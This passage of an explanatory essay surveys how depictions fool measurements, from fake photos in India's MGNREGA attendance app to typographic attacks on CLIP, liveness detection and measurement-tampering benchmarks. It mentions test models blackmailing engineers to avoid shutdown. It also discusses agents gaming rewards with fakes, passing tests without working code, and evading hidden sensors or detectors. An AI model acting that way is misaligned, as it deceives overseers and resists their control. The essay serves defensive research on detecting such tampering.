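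In National Herald's *Congress hits out at Centre over ‘operational problems’ in MGNREGA’s NMMS app*, Jairam Ramesh, spokesman for the opposition Congress party, also argues that fake workers can turn up twice a day to be photographed and do nothing in between. Both pictures would then be live, correctly dated and of the right people. Checking the images more carefully wouldn't help, because being present at two moments doesn't show that someone worked in between.

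### A trial in which the photographs worked

An earlier experiment in India shows that paying people according to photographs can produce what the payer wants. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied teacher attendance at village schools run by Seva Mandir, a nonprofit. According to a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research network that studies policies against poverty, each school had a single teacher, who taught basic Hindi and math to about 20 students, and teachers were absent 44% of the time.

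The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 schools to receive cameras and used the other 60, which had none, as the comparison group. *Monitoring Works*, an earlier working paper on the trial, explains that each teacher in the first group received a camera with a tamper-proof date and time function. A student photographed the teacher and the other students at the start and end of each school day. The organization used the pictures to count the days each teacher had attended and based the teacher's pay on that count.

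Teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the comparison schools, nearly half of the original rate. That is about five more days with a teacher in a month with 25 school days. Test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

The researchers measured this improvement through unannounced visits to both groups of schools rather than from the photographs, so a teacher who faked the pictures would still have been missing when a visitor arrived. The test scores provide a second check, because faked photographs wouldn't have improved children's math. If faking happened at all, it wasn't common enough to cancel the gains.

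The way the photographs were taken probably made them good evidence. Each had to show a group of children at the school, and a child had to take it. To fake a photograph, the teacher would have needed the children's cooperation or a convincing older picture, every morning and afternoon. The time stamps also made it harder to come for a few minutes and count that as a day. In the employment scheme, the supervisor took both photographs and could fill in the record without anyone else.

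The teachers' pictures also showed the intended result more directly. The organization wanted its teachers to be at school, and a dated picture of a teacher among her students shows almost exactly that. Wages for rural work were supposed to pay for labor, which a group portrait shows much less directly.

Seva Mandir also controlled its schools, which J-PAL's summary gives as one reason they suited the experiment. The organization had a reason to look at the pictures, and sixty schools produce about 120 photographs a day, which a small office can examine. J-PAL's French-language page on the trial warns that the method might be hard to transfer to government schools, where teachers usually have more political power and could resist daily monitoring.

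The cameras alone may not have done much. The trial introduced monitoring and attendance-based pay together, and Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the teachers' decisions that teachers responded strongly to the money. The photographs made it possible to pay for attendance, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the pay. It also doesn't show how well the method would have worked over many years, with more time for teachers to learn its weaknesses.

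### How often it happens

Nobody knows the rate of most of these failures. Age checks come closest to having a known rate, because there are counts of the checks and surveys of children who got around them. Ofcom counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, but says it has no reliable evidence on the scale of circumvention by children. A dozen news stories would be consistent with pictures fooling one check in a million (about 69 successes) or one in 10,000 (about 6,900).

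The survey results differ widely, mainly because the questions were different. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the British government, surveyed 2,299 young people and covered every kind of age check, including boxes that users tick to say they are old enough. Ofcom's lower figure covers only stronger checks and the previous 12 months.

| Survey | Ages | What the children reported | Share |
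| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Matters | 9–16 | Any attempt to bypass a check | 32% |
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever getting past any kind of check | 39% |
| Ofcom | 13–17 | Getting past a strong check in the past 12 months | 5% |

BMG Research also asked about methods. About 24% of all the children had got past a check by pretending to be someone older, and 6% of that group had used altered images or disguises, which is roughly 1.4% of all the children. A false date of birth was much more common, at 45% of the same group, or about 11% of all the children. A typed date is also a depiction, since it reports someone's age, so false dates of birth were the most common successful depictions in this survey.

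The 1.4% is still uncertain because it rests on roughly 35 children, and some children may have exaggerated while others may have kept quiet. It also combines disguises with images, and it measures the share of children who succeeded at least once, not the share of checks that failed.

A photo unlocks 64% of the phone models tested, but that figure doesn't show how many phones strangers have unlocked this way, or whether many have tried. The wall tests can't be used to estimate a real-world rate either, because Rober and Paul built the obstacle they wanted to test.

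News reports also overrepresent striking cases. Dong's appearance on the Ningbo screen became an international story because she was famous and the explanation was funny. If the bus had carried the face of an unknown model, the system might have recorded a violation against her without any news coverage. Successful fakes in attendance records are even less visible, since the people who benefit have no reason to report them.

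A count of known discrepancies between the app and the paper muster roll wouldn't solve this, because the two records agree if a supervisor marks the same absent workers as present in both. The Ministry of Rural Development was asked in the Indian parliament for such a count, covering April 2023 to October 2024. The seven kinds of misuse also can't show whether the app increased fraud, because supervisors could already write false names on paper before it existed.

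Estimating the rate would require checking a random sample of accepted records against what was really there. For attendance, that means visiting the worksite unannounced, as the researchers did at the schools, because by the next day the photograph may be the only evidence left.

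## Training choices that teach a model to tell the two apart

When an unannounced visit exposes a false attendance record, the record can be labeled as false and used as a training example. Developers can train an evaluator on such examples in the hope that it will stop accepting fakes. They can also have a model learn several interpretations of its data, switch off the part of a model that makes the mistake, or train a separate detector for success that exists only in the measurements.

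### Adding the fakes to the training set

In the smiley-face dispute, labeling some drawings of smiles "no" would have ruled out the concept "smile shape". Labeled pictures of pedestrians might similarly teach a car to ignore a projected one. Such labels work well against fakes like those in the training set. Robots exploited Schroeder and colleagues' reward model much more often when its training left out videos of failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues' new judges almost stopped accepting empty answers after training on 20,000 opening sentences labeled as incorrect answers. Some of the improvement carried over to other inputs, since the test also included blank spaces and punctuation marks.

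Written labels allow a better test of carryover, because researchers have trained models on one kind of writing and tested them on another. Defense-Prefix, an older method that Hufe and colleagues compared with their own, leaves CLIP's image network unchanged and learns a token to put before every class name. They trained it on photographs with the name of a wrong class printed at a random position. The correct answer was still the object, so each photograph was a negative example for the class named in print.

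They then tested the prefix on three collections of photographs with words on sticky notes. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.2% on the first, from 50.6% to 82.8% on the second and from 61.8% to 71.8% on the third, so the prefix's benefit wasn't limited to printed fonts. However, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on a set of ordinary aircraft photographs without misleading labels.

The carryover depends heavily on the model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Defense-Prefix on five sizes of CLIP. On the second sticky-note collection, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy by 32 points for the smallest model and by less than two points for each of the two largest.

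In another, more discouraging experiment, Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell photographs with added words from the originals, and it separated them perfectly. But some of the originals already contained writing, and the classifier labeled many of these as having no text because it had learned to recognize the way the researchers added words. One of CLIP's own components, which had not been trained for this task, separated the two groups less cleanly, but some of its apparent errors were correct detections of watermarks and copyright tags in the originals.

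All of this carryover is from one kind of writing to another, or from one kind of empty answer to another. None of these experiments trained a model on written labels and then tested it on screens or plastic replicas. I would expect little carryover there, because a printed word and a well-placed screen share hardly any visible features.

### When training on the test improves only the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In earlier tests, models facing fictional ethical dilemmas had sometimes taken drastic actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the tests raised scores on the tests but not on separate audits of the model's behavior.

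Less direct training carried over better. In one set of examples, the model advised people on difficult dilemmas. The researchers thought this worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the misbehavior by more than a factor of three, even though neither resembled the test.

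These experiments suggest that an evaluator's score on familiar fakes is weak evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones, although they didn't involve depictions, and blackmail is a very different failure from accepting a photograph. A developer who trains a face-recognition system on printed photos and screens could keep masks out of training and use them only for testing.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The documents had influenced the models' inductive bias, which also determines which concept the model learns in the smiley-face argument. It would be worth testing whether documents about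 the difference between a strawberry and a picture of one have a similar effect on a reward model.

### Learning both readings and asking which one was meant

When the labels fit two concepts, a system can learn both and ask a person which one they meant. The company Aligned AI created the HappyFaces benchmark to test this. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, the word and the expression always agree. A second, unlabeled set includes some images where they conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD".

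The system has to produce two classifiers, one that goes by the word and one that goes by the expression. Which one is right depends on whether the user wants to extract text or recognize emotions. A person can show which one is right by labeling a single image in which the word and the expression conflict.

The score is the average accuracy of both classifiers over the four combinations of word and expression. A score of 0.75 is easy to reach. Suppose both classifiers get the two agreeing combinations right, as the labeled images teach them to, and guess on the two conflicting ones:

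(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75

Two classifiers that both read the word also score 0.75, because one is always right and the other is right half the time. Only a score above 0.75 indicates that a system has started to separate the word from the expression.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method for this kind of problem, known as DivDis. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or the background. DivDis works in three steps:

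1. A single network has two or more output branches, and training makes each of them match the labels.
2. On unlabeled images, training also makes the branches' answers as independent of one another as possible.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the branches disagree most, and the system keeps the branch that gets the most right.

Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work in the second step. A branch that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. DivDis instead minimizes the mutual information between the two answers, a and b:

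I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. I is zero when the two answers are independent. If yes and no are equally common, I is 1 bit whether the branches always agree or always disagree.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds, using only waterbirds over water and land birds over land as labeled examples. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while a pair of networks trained separately was 34.8% accurate on theirs. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new photographs than two other methods did with 128.

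It is sometimes possible to choose a branch without a conflicting image. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, and in the labeled images the digit always matched the vehicle. A map of the areas that influenced each branch showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who wanted a vehicle classifier could choose the right branch from a single training image.

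DivDis has a clear weakness when conflicts are rare. On HappyFaces, it works best when about half of the unlabeled images are conflicting. The formula explains why. Suppose one branch reads the word perfectly, the other reads the expression perfectly, and yes and no are equally common. If half of the images conflict, the two answers are independent and I is zero. If only 10% conflict, then

I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

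Training therefore penalizes the pair of classifiers that the developer wants. A pair that makes more mistakes could get a lower penalty by disagreeing more often. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also finds this family of methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by having the developer set a minimum share of conflicting images. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled images and the minimum is 10%. ACE finds the 50 images on which the first branch comes closest to "yes" while the second comes closest to "no", and another 50 for the reverse. It trains the branches to disagree more confidently on those 100 images, but not on the other 900.

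The right pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible penalty as long as the true share of conflicts is at least the chosen minimum. In tests on six datasets, a minimum of 10% worked best when 10% of the images conflicted. A minimum of 50% worked best when at least half conflicted, but poorly when fewer did. The results therefore depend on choosing a sensible minimum, although Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the share without labels. *CoinRun* (2023) applies ACE to an agent in a video game, but reports generalization in only one test environment.

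The unlabeled data must include cases in which the depiction appears without the target. No collection of photographs will contain molecular smiley faces. Robot training may be more promising because the robot produces its own videos, and some will show the gripper hovering in front of an object.

The person who chooses between the classifiers must also know what is actually there. Anyone can see that a face marked "SAD" is smiling, but someone who sees only the webcam image of a well-placed screen will answer "strawberry", which selects the classifier that goes by appearance. Asking about such an image does more harm than good unless someone checks the pedestal in person. Two classifiers may also be too few, because the strawberry labels fit at least three concepts.

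### Switching off the part that reads

Developers who already know which depiction causes trouble can try to repair the model directly. CLIP divides an image into patches and gathers information from them into a summary, which determines the image's arrow. The components that move this information are called attention heads. Dyslexify, the method that Hufe and colleagues developed, finds the heads that carry written words into the summary and switches them off:

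1. Add words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contain little other writing. For each head, measure how much of its attention to the image goes to the patches with words.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Go down the list, testing the effect of switching off one more head each time. Keep it off if the model gets better at identifying objects with misleading words on them.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point, or after more than ten heads in a row have failed to help.

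Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the summary to zero. The method needs no retraining. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% of the heads in any model.

Accuracy on the three sticky-note collections rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and collection. On ordinary images, it rarely changed by more than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points. The method also helped a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading words had reduced its accuracy by as much as 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.

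This repair makes the model worse at reading. In a test of choosing the word shown in an image from a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all five models and two versions of the test, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points. Hufe and colleagues advise against using a repaired model where reading matters, and it would be a poor choice for sorting parcels by their labels.

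In one comparison in the Dyslexify paper, a much simpler defense worked better. It used a text detector to find the writing in each image, then blurred it. On images with misleading printed words, this was 2 to 11 points more accurate than Dyslexify for all five models, and it barely affected ordinary images. However, the detector has to run on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once.

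Liu and colleagues published a faster way to find the heads in July 2026. For each head, they sample random directions in its output and calculate which patches drive the output in each direction. The head's score is the average of

text effect / (text effect + effect of the other patches)

They switch off heads that score well above the average for their layer. The search takes less than a minute on 1,280 images with added words and doesn't need labels for the objects. The table gives average accuracy across five CLIP models. The sticky-note columns cover the three collections from before, although the first also contains some digitally added words. The signs are items such as neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates, added with an image editor.

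| Repair | Sticky notes 1 | Sticky notes 2 | Sticky notes 3 | Signs | Ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| July 2026 repair | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Dyslexify because it used far fewer images to find the attention heads than its developers had. Using Dyslexify's published results instead, the new repair's average lead on the three sticky-note collections falls from 6.8 points to 4.6. For one of the five models, those published results are better than the new repair's on two of the three collections.

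Neither repair seems likely to help current vision-language models much. Liu and colleagues tried theirs on seven, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points. One likely reason is that these models use all the image patches instead of a single summary. Hufe and colleagues had warned that text could still influence a model through the patches after their repair, and gave LLaVA as an example.

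QuISE, Lu and colleagues' August 2026 method, changes the image instead of the model, so it also works on models whose internals are private. It has the model identify any text that might influence its answer, then makes two versions of the image, each with that text replaced by a different word unrelated to the question or the image. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer to the original image.

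Suppose the note on the apple says "iPod". If the model answers "apple" both when the note instead says "justice" and when it says "theory", the answer probably doesn't depend on the note. If the question is what the note says, those two answers will probably differ, and QuISE will keep "iPod".

Across four vision-language models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading text and introduced errors in about 1% of the answers that had been right. The corresponding figures were 58% and 1.9% for Dyslexify and 39% and 3.2% for Defense-Prefix, but those two ran on CLIP models, so the comparison is rough. Telling the model to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors. GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy rose from 72.7% to 85.8% with QuISE but fell slightly with that instruction.

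QuISE also makes models worse at reading, though less than it would without the second edited image. On questions that required reading genuine text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE, compared with 40% when the method used only one edited image. QuISE caused no new errors in about 9,000 answers to questions that didn't require reading.

All these repairs deal only with written words. A model that ignores the note on an apple may still accept a plastic apple. The tests also used fixed collections of images, so they don't show what an image generator would learn if its reward came from a repaired model.

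### Detecting success that exists only in the measurements

The last approach doesn't require knowing in advance what the depiction will look like. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even when the outcome hasn't occurred. The best known is a version of the vault problem written as short Python programs. A robber and a protector each take a few actions, and then three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name.

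In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and name. The rock serves as a replica for the hardness sensor, and the shine and name readings are false reports.

Each dataset has two parts. In the trusted part, the situations are simple enough that people can be sure the measurements are correct. The untrusted part is larger and more complicated, and some of its measurements are false, but the detector's developer doesn't know which. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone.

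The detector's result is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, reasoning that it may have to work out what happened to the diamond to predict them. They then try to extract that information with a probe.

Their most successful idea was to learn from failed tampering. Suppose the robber leaves a rock that is hard but not shiny. The measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong even though nobody has checked the vault. A probe can learn to distinguish such cases from trusted ones and may then recognize the same signs when the tampering succeeds and all three measurements agree.

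Another method removes the misleading information first. It finds the direction, n, that separates untrusted examples with all-positive measurements from the rest, and removes it from the model's internal numbers, z:

z′ = z − (z · n)n

Here n has length 1. A probe trained on the trusted examples can then no longer use that direction to predict the measurements, and may use information about the diamond instead. A third method trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fakes will look least like the trusted examples.

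| Dataset | Question the detector has to answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story make its profit target or only fool the auditor? | The failed-tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Did a passage meet a condition, or did other edits leave the same signs? | The failed-tampering probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
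| Function correctness | Does a program work, or does it only pass the listed tests? | No method clearly beat the simple baselines |

The ceiling is a probe trained on the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap on the first two datasets inconsistently. They write in their discussion that some methods almost match the ceiling, but in their results section that none come close.

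The result is weakest on the most realistic task, which is also the closest to the coding shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench*. The text and function datasets contain no cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence of tampering, which may explain some of the difference. The same limitation could apply to an AI that tampers only when it is sure to succeed. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, and had trouble even predicting which tests a program would pass. Newer models might do much better.

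The main improvement since then is that detectors need less information. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE is competitive on the benchmark without measurements from the untrusted part. It needs only the trusted examples and the untrusted situations, and it treats those situations like the unlabeled faces in HappyFaces. This makes it useful where the sensors in the untrusted part are missing or unreliable, but a competitive result doesn't mean that it has closed the gap.

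Even an imperfect detector could be useful. Take 1,000 cases from the untrusted diamond data in which all three measurements are positive, of which 800 are genuine and 200 are fake. If a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine cases, discarding the flagged cases leaves 720 genuine cases and 20 fakes, cutting the share of fakes from 20% to about 2.7%. The developer would still have to choose a threshold for flagging a case, which the 2023 methods don't provide.

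That calculation assumes the fakes stay the same. If a developer penalizes an agent whenever the detector flags its work, training will favor the kinds of tampering the detector misses, and fakes like the 20 that remain could become the most common. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and didn't test this. They suggest that future work use reinforcement-learning agents with an incentive to avoid detection.

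## Specification and measurement choices that make a depiction insufficient

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change what counts as success. In the strawberry example, the AI's score depends on one webcam image, so only the light reaching the lens matters. Adding a kitchen scale under the pedestal, or a person who eats whatever is there, would create a requirement that a picture taped to the lens can't meet. These checks don't require anyone to work out what the agent believes, unlike Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score an agent's own beliefs.

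### Measuring what a depiction lacks

If the goal is to put a strawberry on a pedestal, a scale can catch some substitutes that would fool a camera, because it measures weight rather than light. A screen showing a strawberry would be far too heavy to pass, but someone could easily fill a plastic strawberry to the right weight. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in the scene, so it detects a flat photograph but not a replica with the right shape.

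An evaluator who judges a product by its later use doesn't have to rely on its appearance. A cook will discover that a strawberry is plastic when she tries to slice it, and a program will crash when it calls a missing function. This test is hard to fake, but it may destroy the thing being tested, and it may come long after the agent has collected its reward. It also won't reveal a missing part that nobody tries to use.

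Designers also have to choose how to handle unclear evidence. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function need only reward the agent when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent a reason to make the result visible. A robot hand that blocks the camera's view would then get no reward until it moved aside. This rule doesn't help if a depiction makes it look clear that the task is complete.

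### When three sensors amount to one

Suppose a fake strawberry passes a check 10% of the time. If it has to pass three checks with unrelated weaknesses, it passes them all with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three cameras facing the same printed picture offer much less protection. A picture that is good enough for one camera is probably good enough for the other two, so it may still pass all three 10% of the time.

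Even a small shared weakness matters. Suppose 1% of fakes fool all three checks, and the other 99% pass each check independently 9.1% of the time. Each check on its own still accepts 10% of fakes, but the share that passes all three is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

That is more than ten times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the few fakes that pass every check. Training would reward an agent most reliably for those fakes.

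*FMA-Net* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for face recognition that uses a color image, a depth map and an infrared image to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera. With all three sensors, its average error on a standard collection of real and fake faces was 0.66%. When the depth and infrared images were missing, the system estimated both from the color image, and the error rose to 5.23%. The error was 2.55% without only the depth sensor and 1.70% without only the infrared sensor.

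The generated images fill the same input slots as the real ones, but they contain no new measurement of the face, so a depth estimate made from a photograph inherits the photograph's weaknesses. The comparison is consistent with this, although it doesn't isolate the effect perfectly because Gao and colleagues also trained the detector with inputs missing.

Extra checks also reject more honest work. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of real strawberries, together they reject about 14%. Sensors that measure different things can still share a weak point, for example if one computer collects all the readings and the agent can alter them there. Measurement-tampering detectors are meant for that case.

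### Two error rates and a fresh response

Presentation-attack detection, which tries to tell live people from photos, screens and masks, is the most thoroughly tested engineering version of this problem. The international standard for testing it, from ISO/IEC (2023), defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the system accepts as real.
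- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as fake.

Neither APCER nor BPCER is very informative alone, because a system can get an APCER of zero by rejecting everyone or a BPCER of zero by accepting everyone.

The standard requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake, and ISO/IEC illustrates why with two systems. One detects every fake of nine kinds but misses every fake of a tenth. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, 90%, but is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get through every time. A model trained against the first system could learn to exploit it in the same way, since only the tenth kind would earn a reward.

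Many systems try to keep out photos and recordings by asking for a fresh response, such as a blink or a turn of the head. Engineers call these systems active, to distinguish them from passive systems, which judge an image or video without asking the person to do anything. In the strawberry example, the evaluator could ask the AI to roll the strawberry over while the webcam is running. This protects the step from the object to the image by showing that the image responds to events happening now.

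If a system requests one of eight movements at random and an impostor has a recording of only one, the recording passes one time in eight. With three separate requests, it passes all three one time in 512. A fake that can respond to requests, such as a person in a mask or software that animates a face in real time, can still pass.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test of six active and 15 passive systems. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of screens and printed pictures, but one missed 88%. The median active system accepted real users 85% of the time, while the median passive system made no errors with them. The error rate for active systems was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people.

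The department ran a follow-up in 2025 and set limits on each error rate in advance. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active systems, which ask the user for a response, met the limit on accepted fakes, compared with one of 12 passive systems. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real users. Asking for a response may therefore improve security somewhat but reduce convenience, although six active systems are too few to be sure.

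Active and passive liveness checks may also complement each other. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, while its passive system blocked every attack in class C.

A system that works well in an office may not work well elsewhere. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems for detecting fakes on photographs of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of real people. In office light, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on all three phones. Only four did so when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in low light. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on one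 phone. The study didn't measure how many fakes got through, but an operator who loosens the threshold to reject fewer real people will usually let in more fakes.

### Kinds of fake that were not in training

According to ISO/IEC, error rates for one set of fakes can't be assumed to apply to another. The standard notes that it is easy to define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint from current materials, so no test can cover them all. Researchers can still estimate how a detector handles unfamiliar fakes by leaving one kind out of training and then testing on it.

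*CPG-PAD* (2026) describes a detector that uses only ordinary color images. Its developers trained it on 13 kinds of fake and tested it on the fourteenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every kind. The table gives the average of the two error rates for this detector and for FMA-Net, which used color, depth and infrared.

| Test | Familiar kinds | New kinds, average | Hardest new kind |
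| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, first collection | 0.66% | 1.21% | 5.42% (glasses) |
| Gao and colleagues, second collection | 0.14% | 3.17% | 12.99% (disguised eyes) |
| *CPG-PAD* | – | 1.02% | 4.45% (an eye covering) |

These are big improvements. An older detector in Gao and colleagues' comparison had an error of 1.8% on familiar kinds but 49.7%, about the same as guessing, on flexible masks it hadn't been trained on.

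The low averages are somewhat optimistic, though. For CPG-PAD, the researchers set the threshold using scores from the test itself, which a company facing an unknown fake can't do. When the threshold is strict enough to miss only 1% of the new fakes, the detector rejects 6.65% of real faces on average, and 57% when the new fake is the eye covering.

Results for irises are much worse. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) built detectors on five large general-purpose vision models, including CLIP. They left out one of four categories at a time: patterned contact lenses, paper prints, synthetic irises and diseased eyes (which look unusual but aren't fake). When they left out contact lenses, the error on them was typically close to 50%.

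Adapting the vision models to the familiar categories often made them worse on unfamiliar ones. One detector's error on unseen synthetic irises rose from 34.8% to 49.7%. But the same kind of adaptation often helped with familiar fakes in images from a different collection, where one error fell to 1.8%. A developer who tested only on those images would have concluded that the adaptation worked.

The difference between the face and iris results may come from how much the unseen fakes differed from those used in training. When Gao and colleagues left printed photos out of training, they kept paper masks, which are similar. A patterned contact lens is not as similar to paper prints or diseased eyes. Gao and colleagues' face detector also had depth and infrared sensors, which can reveal that something isn't a face without examples of that kind of fake.

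### Where an image came from

A record of an image's origin helps protect the image between the camera and the evaluator. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature, a code calculated from the pixels and a secret key. If anyone changes the pixels afterward, the signature no longer matches. An agent that controls the computer between the webcam and the evaluator can't substitute a stored picture of a strawberry unless it also gets the key. The signature should also cover the time the image was taken, or the agent could reuse a genuine image from last week.

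Signing a photograph does not affect what is in front of the lens, so a signed photograph can be a genuine photograph of a screen. India's attendance app had the same problem when supervisors photographed old photographs.

The ISO/IEC standard for presentation-attack detection covers only attacks at the capture device, so a system can pass every such test and still accept video that never came from a camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) addresses attacks that inject such video into remote identity checks. A virtual camera is software that other programs treat as a camera, so it can supply a recording as if it were live. An evaluator that relies on images therefore needs protection against both fakes shown to the camera and video that bypasses it.

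### Checks that never affect the reward

Developers can also keep one measurement out of training. This withheld check can reveal that a step in the chain has failed, though it doesn't strengthen any of the steps. If a side camera had filmed the robot hand in 2017 without contributing to its reward, the footage would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The unannounced visits in the teacher-attendance trial provided a similar check, because the teachers' pay depended on the photographs and not on the visits.

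A withheld check becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose a flawed training method has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck, and developers keep changing the method until something passes. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one flawed method has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developers have selected for passing the check even though the agent never saw it. A capable agent might also discover a hidden sensor and plan around it.

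Howard and colleagues write that companies can train their detectors on public collections of real and fake faces, so a test on those collections overstates how well the detectors will handle new people. Fair tests need newly collected images or a set that the developers have never had access to.

### How often to inspect

Random inspection goes around the whole chain by looking at the pedestal itself. It is expensive, so the practical question is how rarely someone can do it. Suppose honest work costs an agent 10, faking costs 1, and getting caught costs a further 50. If an inspector checks a fraction q of the work and always recognizes a fake, faking pays when

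1 + 50q < 10, or q < 9/50 = 18%

If faking costs 6, the threshold falls to 4/50, or 8%, so cheaper fakes require more inspection. Smaller penalties do too, since halving the penalty to 25 doubles both thresholds.

Real inspectors make both kinds of error from the standard. Let a be the share of fakes they accept and b the share of honest work they reject, with the same penalty of 50 for anyone they reject. Faking then pays when

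q < 9 / [50 × (1 − a − b)]

In the 2025 test, one active system from the company Idemia accepted 3.3% of fakes and rejected 4.8% of real users. An inspector with those error rates would raise the threshold only from 18% to 19.6%. An inspector that misses 88% of fakes, like the worst system in the earlier test, would raise it to 150% even with no false rejections, so faking would be worthwhile even if that inspector checked everything.

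Delay also weakens inspection. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 50 that arrives 200 steps later counts as only 6.7. Faking then reduces the total reward by at most 7.7, which is less than honest work does, even if someone eventually catches every fake. This is the main weakness of relying on later use to catch fakes, unless the evaluator also withholds the reward until then.

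The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict the inspections. If inspectors come only on Mondays, the agent can do honest work on Mondays and fake it on other days. An inspector who relies on the agent's own photographs checks only a depiction of the pedestal.

### Keeping to approved plans

These checks all look for evidence of a strawberry, but another approach, which Yudkowsky calls conservatism, restricts how the AI gets one. The AI makes its plans as similar as possible to those that people labeled as successes. If every strawberry in the examples came from the same supermarket, the AI buys the same brand there. This constrains the steps before the strawberry reaches the pedestal and would rule out most plans that involve screens.

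Restricting an AI to plans similar to approved ones may not exclude depictions, depending on how the system measures similarity. Buying a plastic strawberry instead of a real one at the same supermarket, carrying it home and putting it on the pedestal matches the approved plan in almost every step. To reject this plan, the system has to give a lot of weight to the one step that differs, and a false receipt could hide even that difference. This conservatism also rules out good plans that nobody has tried, and leaves the AI without a plan if the supermarket closes.

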